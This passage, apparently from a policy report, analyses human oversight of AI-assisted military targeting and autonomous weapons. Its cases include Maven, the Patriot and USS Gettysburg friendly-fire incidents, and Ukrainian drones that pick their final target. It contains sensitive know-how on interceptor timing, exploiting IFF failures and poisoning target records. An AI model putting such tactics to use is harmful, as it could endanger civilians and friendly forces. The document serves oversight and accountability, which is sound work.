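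| Sort cases by risk and data age | 45 minutes for each of the 200 riskiest, under 7 for the others | Sorting can rely on the same bad data |
| Review the list before the war | 13 people finish in one working week | Sites can change afterwards, and new targets appear |
| Add staff | 21 people on duty can give each target 30 minutes | Trained reviewers are scarce |
| Let AI do part of the checking | If it halves the human work, ten people can review 960 a day | Reviewers may stop checking what the software has cleared |

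For fixed targets, the first priority should be reviewing the list before the war, when staff can do it in ordinary working hours and have time to order new imagery. If 2% of sites change use each year, fewer than one in 1,000 will change in the week after the review. War can make sites change faster, so staff still need to do a final check before the strike. Early review can't cover targets that appear during the fighting, but it gives reviewers more time for them.

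The best use of whatever time remains is to sort the targets so that those with a higher risk of error or civilian harm get longer reviews. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets have old records or are close to homes, schools or clinics. Giving each of them 45 minutes takes 150 of the 240 hours available and leaves nearly seven minutes for each of the other 800. The model's confidence should not determine a target's group, since it may not reflect the age of the record.

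A bad record can wrongly send a target to the short review. A clerk may have entered a false verification date, or a new clinic may be missing from every list. An enemy who can alter records would try to make a site look low-risk. Reviewers should therefore give a random sample of the low-risk cases a full review. Checking 40 of the 800 for 45 minutes each would take 30 hours and leave just under five minutes for each of the rest. Even if all 40 were sound, up to about 7% of the low-risk group could be wrong, so the headquarters would need to combine samples over many days.

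Limiting the flow of recommendations to what reviewers can handle protects them when the other measures fall short. The software would hold new recommendations until a reviewer was free, and commanders would see how many were waiting. They could then change the order or send more reviewers, but they couldn't clear the backlog by having people click faster. The limit should also leave some slack. In the single-reviewer example, filling only 80% of the reviewer's time means 4.8 cases an hour and an average delay of 50 minutes.

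Adding staff shortens queues quickly once the new people are trained, but it does little to fix outdated records if everyone consults the same database. If the claims about Maven are right, 20 people can now do work that once took 2,000. Cost would then be a weak objection to adding reviewers, because a force could move 63 of the others into review and still save more than 1,900 positions.

Software can save time by gathering a recent image, the date of each record and a list of nearby civilian sites before the reviewer opens the case. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". Reviewers would still have to check for civilian sites themselves, at least in the riskier cases, because the software will miss some.

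A bill that three House members from both parties introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would stop one model from serving as the only check on another. But people wrote the false record for Minab, so a commander could arguably have met the requirement by consulting it. A better rule would require recent, independent evidence.

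### The military case for speed

Speed has military value. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and a slow decision may let it fire again at a city or an airbase. ARI is critical of current systems but accepts that AI can help a force observe, decide and act faster than its enemy. Two people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the system reduced Iran's ability to strike back. US officials also value how quickly it can reselect targets, because this helps keep Iran from rebuilding its forces, as Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

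The clearest benefit of speed may be in protecting aircrews. According to a US Air Force general cited in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This supports fast warnings but is a poor reason to approve strikes quickly, because a pilot who reacts to a false warning may only have to take a longer route, while a strike on a false target can kill the people inside a building.

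Much of the urgency in approving targets comes from the attacker's own decisions. The United States and Israel decided when to attack Iran, and many of the fixed sites had been in their files for years. Planners could have rechecked those sites during the months of preparation without giving up surprise. Even after the war began, they could have had the urgent targets reviewed first. If 300 of the 1,000 targets were air defences, missile launchers and similar threats, ten reviewers spending half an hour on each target could have finished those 300 in 15 hours and the whole list early on the third day.

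Waiting gives the enemy time to move people and equipment out of the remaining sites. That risk may justify striking a missile depot on the first day, but it is a weaker reason to strike a building whose current use nobody has checked.

Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November. Cooper judges that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. Even if he is right, the United States may not have needed to strike all of the first 1,000 targets in one day. Planners could be required to give a reason for each fixed site they want to strike before its review is complete. If they have no reason beyond the size of the first day's list, the strike can wait for the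 review.

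## Setting limits in advance when there is no time for review

A strike on a fixed site can usually wait for a check, but an incoming missile may leave only seconds. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 28 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres a second, which will hit in 40 seconds. To leave time for another shot after a miss, the ship's first interceptor should meet the missile 10 kilometres out. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second takes ten seconds to get there, so the crew must launch it when the missile is 17 kilometres away, about 16 seconds after detection. If six missiles arrive together, the crew has less than three seconds to assess each one.

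Close-range defences have even less time. In 2024 a Phalanx, an automated gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, stopped a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the destroyer USS Gravely, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Even at the speed of an airliner, a missile covers a mile in six or seven seconds.

If there is no time to review each engagement, human judgment has to come earlier, when a commander decides whether to switch on an automatic mode, where, for how long and against what. An order might let a battery engage ballistic missiles automatically for two hours with a person on the loop, but keep a person in the loop to approve engaging anything that could be an aircraft. The commander needs good data to write such an order, including which weapons the enemy has and which friendly or civilian aircraft will pass through the area.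 A mistake in that data can affect every engagement until somebody changes the order.

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires US autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get more input from their operator. This works only if developers have built in the necessary settings, and ARI argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has this problem because its automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. Its engagement software came from Safeguard, which was designed to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to confuse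 with missiles.

### What each limit can contain

A limit on **target type** restricts which classes of object the system may attack. It protects a correctly identified airliner despite a false report that the flight is hostile, but not an airliner that the system has classified as a missile. Strict physical criteria reduce that risk. For example, few aircraft would match a rule limited to objects falling steeply at several times the speed of sound.

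A limit on **area** keeps mistakes inside a chosen zone, which helps most where there are few civilians, such as open sea. If the weapon has false data about its own position, the boundary will be in the wrong place. The right area also depends on how old the intelligence is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may contain many other vehicles. According to the article, it is unclear whether US policy would let the swarm search for them one by one.

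A limit on **duration** gives a system fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft an hour pass a battery that mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile. Over 30 days in automatic mode, the battery has about a 76% chance of making at least one such mistake. If the crew uses automatic mode only during ten hours of expected attacks, the chance falls to about 2%. A time limit does not correct a record that was wrong at the start, and the enemy may attack when automatic mode is off.

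A cap on the **number of engagements** stops a repeating fault, such as interference that keeps producing false tracks, from causing a long series of attacks. It can't prevent the first wrong shot, and an enemy can use up the allowance with cheap decoys. A low cap would also be useless for defences that must stop many targets at once, such as the turret in Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*.

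A list of **excluded places** can protect a hospital that a model has labelled as military, provided the hospital is on the list and the weapon's navigation is accurate. A list drawn up from the old record for Minab would have left out the school. Lists of places also can't protect people on the move, such as refugees on a road.

**Requiring sensors to agree** limits the effect of a single sensor's failure. Suppose each sensor recognises 95% of missiles and mistakes 1% of friendly aircraft for missiles, and the sensors' errors are independent.

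| Rule for firing | Missiles recognised | Friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles in 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 100 |
| Both of two sensors | 90% | 1 |
| Any two of three sensors | 99% | 3 |

A third sensor makes up for the missiles that the two-sensor rule misses, though it also causes slightly more false alarms. But a good decoy or a fault in a shared data link can mislead all three sensors at once, and then the calculation no longer holds.

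An abort lets a person stop an attack after launch if new evidence reveals a mistake. It requires a working link to the weapon, enough flight time and someone who notices the mistake. If the whole crew is looking at the same false track, nobody has a reason to abort.

A **safe response** is what a weapon is programmed to do when its communications link or a data check fails, such as hold fire, circle, or crash in an empty area. Only faults that the system detects trigger this response, so false data that passes every check will not. The weapon also needs working navigation to reach an empty area, and navigation may be what failed.

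### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Secretary, found that the batteries also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Two of their 11 engagements therefore hit friendly aircraft.

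The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Army had set very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched them. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded signal, which equipment on board answers automatically. The software also treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile.

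The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The supposed missile was an aircraft. The crew queried it and got no answer, most likely because its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through another battery's radio relay and could not see the wider air picture.

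If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An American investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The advance limits therefore look like the larger failure, since a crew could obey them and still shoot down an ally.

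Hawley explains that commanders then left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any shot. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

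An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, finding that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crew believed they had fired at a missile. The officer had either forgotten or never known which mode the batteries were in. A display reading "ready will fire automatically" might have helped more than the standby rule.

The British inquiry concluded that the missile criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, better links between air defence systems, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control. It noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000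 flights, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile engaged. With so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought the Patriot batteries should hardly have been shooting at aircraft, since the coalition controlled the sky. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he said that if Patriot couldn't tell missiles from planes, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, adds that commanders must keep reviewing such rules as the situation changes.

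### A similar failure in the Red Sea

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the ship's data link and identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks. The ship's crew labelled the jets "unknown" and then mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

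The Patriot that hit the F/A-18 in 2003 fired automatically, whereas the Gettysburg's captain made the decision to fire, with much the same kind of bad data. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on duty did not know the IFF was down. A rule that banned engagements of aircraft-like tracks near the carrier during IFF failures would have helped only if someone had told the crew about the failure. The Navy found that software problems linked to IFF affected other ships too, and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis weapon system.

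The incident also exposed a weakness in relying on an abort. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the battle watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. Crews need to practise stopping an engagement as often as starting one, and any friendly pilot's call to cease fire should be enough to pause it.

### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

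In Ukraine, jamming often makes human approval difficult even when there is time for it. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025 that both sides had drones that lock on to the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine had installed such systems in thousands of drones and said that humans must make any decision to strike. Breaking Defense (2025) cites an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

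If a pilot locks on to a particular tank 500 metres away, a drone flying at 100 km/h will reach it in 18 seconds. Little is likely to change in that time, so the attack remains close to what the pilot chose. But the lock can still fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

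When the software can search for targets, it is less clear what the pilot has chosen. A Ukrainian pilot known as Mex told Reuters that if he set an aim point two or three kilometres from a car, the system would adjust to the car. It had been trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. With several cars in the area, the software might well be choosing between them. Wood and colleagues distinguish autonomy that takes over when the link is lost from autonomy that makes the final selection within limits set by people. Mex's description suggests that one guidance system can do both.

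Limits set before launch matter more on longer flights. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI improved particular functions but did not provide full autonomy. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets in Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres. At 100 km/h, a flight of that distance takes two hours, long enough for a military convoy to leave a car park and civilian lorries to arrive.

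Some long-range Ukrainian drones navigate by comparing the ground below with satellite images loaded before launch, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). This protects them from false satellite-navigation signals, but the stored images, like target records, can go out of date.

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reports, citing the New York Times, that Ukrainian investigators believe AI chose the drone's final target. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) adds that the drone had been trained to identify propane tanks and had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off. It missed the tanks and hit a wall near people who were sheltering.

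If this account is right, the operators had limited both the place and the type of target, and the AI may have identified the tanks correctly. But the limits did not account for the drone missing its target. In a city, the permitted area has to be free of civilians for some distance around the target, or identifying the target correctly will not protect them.

### When a data alarm sounds during an attack

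Suppose the ship's crew has begun to engage an apparent missile when a warning reports that IFF has failed. Stopping could let a real missile through, and continuing could destroy a friendly or civilian aircraft. If a missile hit would kill 30 people on average, continuing costs fewer lives when

chance that the missile is real > people aboard the aircraft ÷ (people aboard the aircraft + 30)

| What the object might be instead | People aboard | Continue if the chance of a real missile is above |
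|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 2 | 6% |
| Small transport aircraft | 20 | 40% |
| Airliner | 200 | 87% |

The comparison is useful for writing the rules beforehand, because nobody can estimate these chances reliably in 16 seconds. Counting lives does not settle every moral or legal question, however. A ship near a busy civilian air route needs a much stricter rule than the same ship in closed airspace. An attack on a fixed depot should usually be stopped, because a delay seldom leads to deaths on the attacker's side.

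If a battery shuts down whenever identification friend or foe (IFF) fails, an enemy can disable it by jamming IFF, then fire missiles a minute later. But always continuing to operate would make the alarm useless, and the battery could shoot down another friendly aircraft whose IFF is silent, as happened with the Tornado.

After the second Patriot incident, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

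A better response is to keep part of the defence running but narrow what it may attack. After an IFF alarm, the system could continue to engage objects on a steep ballistic path, which an aircraft could hardly imitate, and leave decisions about everything else to a person. It could also wait longer before firing. If the ship in the example holds its first interceptor until the approaching object is 10 kilometres away instead of 17, the crew gets ten more seconds, in which an aircraft might turn or answer its radio. But if the object is a missile, the interceptor would meet it about 6 kilometres out, leaving less room for a second shot.

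An enemy can exploit this arrangement, for instance by jamming IFF to gain those ten seconds, but that would help the enemy much less than switching off the whole defence would. A separate sensor that doesn't rely on IFF, such as a camera, would reduce the gain further. Exercises should include false alarms that an opposing team triggers on purpose, so that commanders can measure how many missiles get through and how many friendly aircraft the defence attacks.

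Attack drones face the equivalent problem when they lose contact with their pilots. If every drone aborts when this happens, a jammer protects everything around it, including the real targets. A force could let a drone continue only if a pilot has confirmed a particular target within the last 20 seconds and the image still matches. A drone that has lost the image or is still searching would abort. This rule would give up some of the higher success rate that Bondar estimates, but it would keep the software from choosing a replacement target.

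### Whether advance limits count as human control

The United States holds that advance limits can be enough. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of human judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. This position has some merit, because a commander who spends an hour studying air traffic before switching on a defence may exercise more judgment than an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds. But the commander can't foresee every object that will appear, and the Patriot incidents happened under limits set in advance.

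Hawley is more cautious. He accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because people approving each shot would be overwhelmed. But he warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that people are bad at watching for rare failures over long periods. On this view, a system with preset limits still needs a skilled crew, even if the crew will rarely have time to intervene.

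Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the area, duration, scale and situations of the weapons' use. An incoming missile is always a military object, but a lorry may or may not be one, depending on whether it is carrying ammunition or flour. US policy partly recognises this difference, since it exempts supervised systems from a special senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships against missiles and other objects.

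A system restricted to attacking objects can still misclassify them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Patriot incidents and the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. An airliner is an object with people inside, so a rule that allows attacks only on missiles protects those people only as well as the system can tell airliners from missiles.

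Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that no autonomous system should target people, and the ICRC recommends banning such weapons. Sensors rarely show whether a person is a combatant, and better data would not fully solve this, because someone may surrender after the last update. The United States has argued in UN talks that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate. That may be true when the software guides a weapon to a target chosen by a human operator, but accuracy does not help if the software has chosen the wrong person.

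The evidence best supports advance limits for defences against missiles, in airspace where commanders know which aircraft are flying and identification friend or foe (IFF) works. The evidence is much weaker for weapons that search for vehicles, and weakest for those that search for people. A ban on selecting people as targets would also need rules for cases such as motorcycles, which Mex's guidance system had learned to recognise, because a moving motorcycle has a rider.

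## Approving systems, keeping records and assigning responsibility

Before a commander can set limits on a system, an official has to approve it for use. That official seldom examines the training data or the target database personally, and relies on evidence from developers, testers and security staff. The programme manager is a poor choice for this role, because a late delivery usually hurts a programme manager's career more than a badly documented dataset does. The commander whose forces will use the system should also sign the approval, since a model good enough for finding ships may not be good enough for choosing buildings in a city.

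| Evidence | What the approver should ask | A reason to withhold approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | Where and when did each part of the data originate, and who labelled it? | The supplier cannot list its sources. |
| Test results | How did the system do in the terrain, weather and deception expected here? | There is only one overall accuracy figure. |
| Security findings | Who can change the data, and what did testers manage to change? | Serious flaws have no repair date. |
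| Reviewer performance | How many planted outdated records did reviewers catch in the time they will really have? | Nobody has tested the reviewers. |
| Data owners | Who must correct each source, and how quickly? | The answer is a committee or a vacant post. |

The approver can combine these results into one estimate. Suppose 4% of recommendations are based on outdated records, automated checks catch half of those, and reviewers catch a quarter of the rest. About 1.5% of all recommendations would get past both (0.04 × 0.5 × 0.75), or 15 in a list of 1,000 targets. An official who has to accept 15 wrong targets in writing will probably ask harder questions than one who only certifies that the system is reliable.

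An approval should state the use it covers. If testers tried a vehicle detector only over desert and with only one drone camera, the approval can list that camera, that terrain and the types of vehicle in the tests. It can also lapse when the developer changes the model.

A named owner matters most when somebody reports a mistake. At Minab, an analyst's remark about changes at the site never reached the planners. Suppose the building's label had had an owner, and the database marked the entry as unverified if the owner didn't answer such a remark within 30 days. The building would then have come off the target list even if nobody had acted.

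### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The current version of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before fielding, which means putting them into operational use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second. Fielding includes the operational use of prototypes, so calling a weapon a prototype does not exempt it from the second approval.

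Before the weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use. Relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources, and testers must try it against realistic enemy countermeasures. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can require a new senior review. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

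The directive does not cover decision-support software that isn't part of a weapon system, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's conclusion that the directive does not cover decision support at all is therefore too broad. The same software could be covered when it runs inside a missile launcher but not when it runs on a headquarters computer that sends its results to the launcher. Even inside the launcher, it would need testing and a legal review but not the senior approvals.

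The directive's standard for a weapon is also largely whether it does what its operators intended. It is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The officers who approved the Minab strike intended to hit that building, although nobody has shown that they meant to hit a school. A missile that reached the intended coordinates would arguably have met this standard. A rule for decision support would also need to cover whether the target was what the record described.

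### The overdue revision and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* also reports that the memorandum reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. Yearly reviews seem reasonable because AI systems now change within months. The 90-day deadline is harder to defend for rules about testing, because the effects of a careless deletion might not appear until a war.

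Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards would increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy could deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. If the incident happened in an allied country, the United States might lose its bases there. An enemy could bring this about by feeding the weapon false data at the right moment, without having to defeat it.

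Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision support systems, and which staff were working on the risk to civilians. He wanted answers by 26 June. His question about decision support concerns the directive's largest gap, which a revision could close by covering any software that recommends targets.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have been made public by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo deadlines that Vincent lists cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress about purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

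Congress could limit what a revision removes. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would be recorded in a central repository. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds these conditions, which an inspector could check. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

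The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December, as Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a repository for test and evaluation, changes to an alternative testing route for some programmes, and a pilot of automated data security tools for AI systems. These provisions could help with testing and security, but they do not replace the Senate committee's conditions on human control. Negotiators often change or drop a committee's wording, so the June draft cannot be relied on as law.

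### Gaps in the rules for buying software

Decision-support systems that fall outside the directive must still follow the Pentagon's rules for buying software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well those rules would guide a team buying a hypothetical system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. For comparison, they did the same for a conventional flight-planning program. They rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

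| Task | Guidance for the targeting system | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Managing data | Partial | Minimum standards for provenance, label quality and dataset versions |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the team finds the supplementary guidance on AI |
| Security and tracing | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Support after delivery | Partial | How much drift should trigger retraining or a new approval |
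| Human oversight | Partial | A required review of whether people can really override the system |

The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from AI's special requirements. Lugo and Davis warn that after a bad strike, the team might be unable to tell a software attack from poisoned data or a compromised model. They also warn that a retrained model could be released as an ordinary software update, without the checks that a change in its behaviour requires.

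One person made all the ratings, and the study covered planning rules as they stood in November 2025, not what programme offices do in practice. A good office could fill every gap itself, but the quality of the checks would then depend on which office bought the system. Lugo and Davis propose a compulsory annex on training and test data, and written conditions that would trigger retraining, withdrawal or renewed approval. A buyer could put both into a contract without waiting for new rules.

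Even explicit testing rules need people to apply them. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth had already ordered the office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Experts have warned that the Pentagon lacks the workforce and test facilities to verify fast-changing AI systems independently, according to a summary from the Royal Australian Air Force.

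The cuts to civilian-protection teams before the Iran war make this worse, since those teams know which local records tend to be wrong. If testers and civilian-harm specialists are both scarce, an approver will have to rely more on the supplier's test results. The approver could at least ask another unit to repeat a few tests on data the supplier has never seen.

### British, NATO and UN rules

British policy is broader than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), issued in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including software that only advises. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams must manage the quality, bias and security of their data. The policy gives a British approver a clearer basis for questioning a target-ranking program. However, it is an internal policy, and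 outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the ministry applies it.

NATO has principles rather than detailed rules. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to AI that is traceable, reliable and tested for well-defined uses, but leaves much of the checking to national procedures. Alliance systems also depend on data from national agencies. A French analyst who finds an error in an American target record may be able to dispute the entry but not correct it. NATO, which bought its own version of Maven in 2025, therefore needs named data owners even more than a single country does.

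Legal reviews of new weapons are a separate check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

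Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". Reviewing it anyway seems sensible if its output strongly influences whom a force attacks. A review can establish whether users can tell civilians from fighters with the software, but it can't guarantee that next month's target list will be accurate. Retraining is a harder problem, because an updated model may behave quite differently from the one the lawyers reviewed. The approver could require a new legal review whenever an update changes the types of target or raises the error rate for civilians.

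On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

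The eventual rules may do little about the systems that now produce most target lists. Bot Mutiny, summarising The Intercept, explains that the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which leaves out Maven. A state could comply with the rules and still bomb a school because of an outdated record.

### The records an investigator needs

After a strike goes wrong, investigators have to establish what data the system had and what its users knew at the time. The current database may not show this, because somebody may have corrected it since. Software should automatically save the following information for every recommendation, whether or not the reviewer approves it.

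| Record | Invented example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Site entry, version 14 | Whether somebody changed the entry after the strike |
| Data age | Building's use last verified in March 2013 | Whether planners relied on old evidence |
| Model version | Vehicle detector 6.2, with its settings | Whether an update introduced the error |
| What the reviewer saw | A saved copy of the screen, with any warnings | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the problem |
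| Time spent | Opened at 09:14:05, approved at 09:14:31 | Whether there was time for a proper check |

With the saved data and model, investigators can rerun the recommendation and change one thing at a time. If the system still recommends the site after they replace the old record with a correct one, the record was not the only fault. A language model may give a different answer each time, so the log also needs to include the model's original output and the documents it retrieved.

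The time a reviewer spends on a target can mislead investigators about how carefully the reviewer checked it. A file can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer answers the phone, and a 26-second approval may follow an hour's work on the same target the day before. Investigators should check which images and records the reviewer opened, including in earlier reviews. A very short review with no earlier one is still strong evidence that nobody checked much.

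Records of strikes would be easy to store. At 10 gigabytes per strike, enough for several video clips, the 13,000 strikes of the air campaign in Iran would need 130 terabytes, which fits on seven large hard drives. Protecting the records from tampering is harder, because the unit under investigation and the software's supplier both have reasons to want an embarrassing entry to disappear. A separate office should therefore hold a signed copy that neither can alter.

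Such logs could settle some of the arguments about Minab, since saved screens would show who, if anyone, saw a warning about the age of the record.

### Getting findings into databases and models

Errors in target records must be corrected before the investigation's final report, which may take many months. Suppose investigators discover on the second day of a war that a target record describes a clinic as a barracks. The record's owner should correct it that day, and software should find every pending target that relies on the same entry. The next step is to look for similar mistakes in other entries, such as those from the same source or those for buildings on the edge of a base that were last verified in the same year. Commanders can hold those targets while staff check them.

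If the false label also entered a training set, developers have to correct the affected images and retrain the model. Testers should then add the case to the system's approval tests and rerun the original request to confirm that the software no longer recommends the clinic. They could also add the case to the errors planted to test reviewers.

Near misses should go through the same process. When a reviewer stops a strike because a record is out of date, nobody is killed, but the same fault may cause the next disaster. The Senate committee's proposed repository would include near misses, but people are more likely to report their own mistakes if doing so won't end their careers. After an aircraft accident, the US military often runs a confidential safety investigation separately from the legal one. This would also suit targeting errors, as long as confidentiality did not stop the legal inquiry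 from getting the logs.

### What the Somalia figures can prove

Reviewers can use a log to explain one strike, but they need the outcomes of many strikes to judge whether a system makes them safer. Shabibi's study of early Maven use in Somalia, for the monitoring group Airwars, is a rare public attempt to do this. Deaths per strike rose after the software arrived, and the share of strikes in which civilians were reported killed or injured rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, according to Bot Mutiny.

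That is roughly 9 of 64 strikes before and 31 of 153 after. If the risk per strike had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. The strike rules had also become looser, lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

The version in The Intercept (Shabibi, 2026) is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline gives the order of events correctly, but readers may take it to mean that Maven caused the deaths, which the data cannot show.

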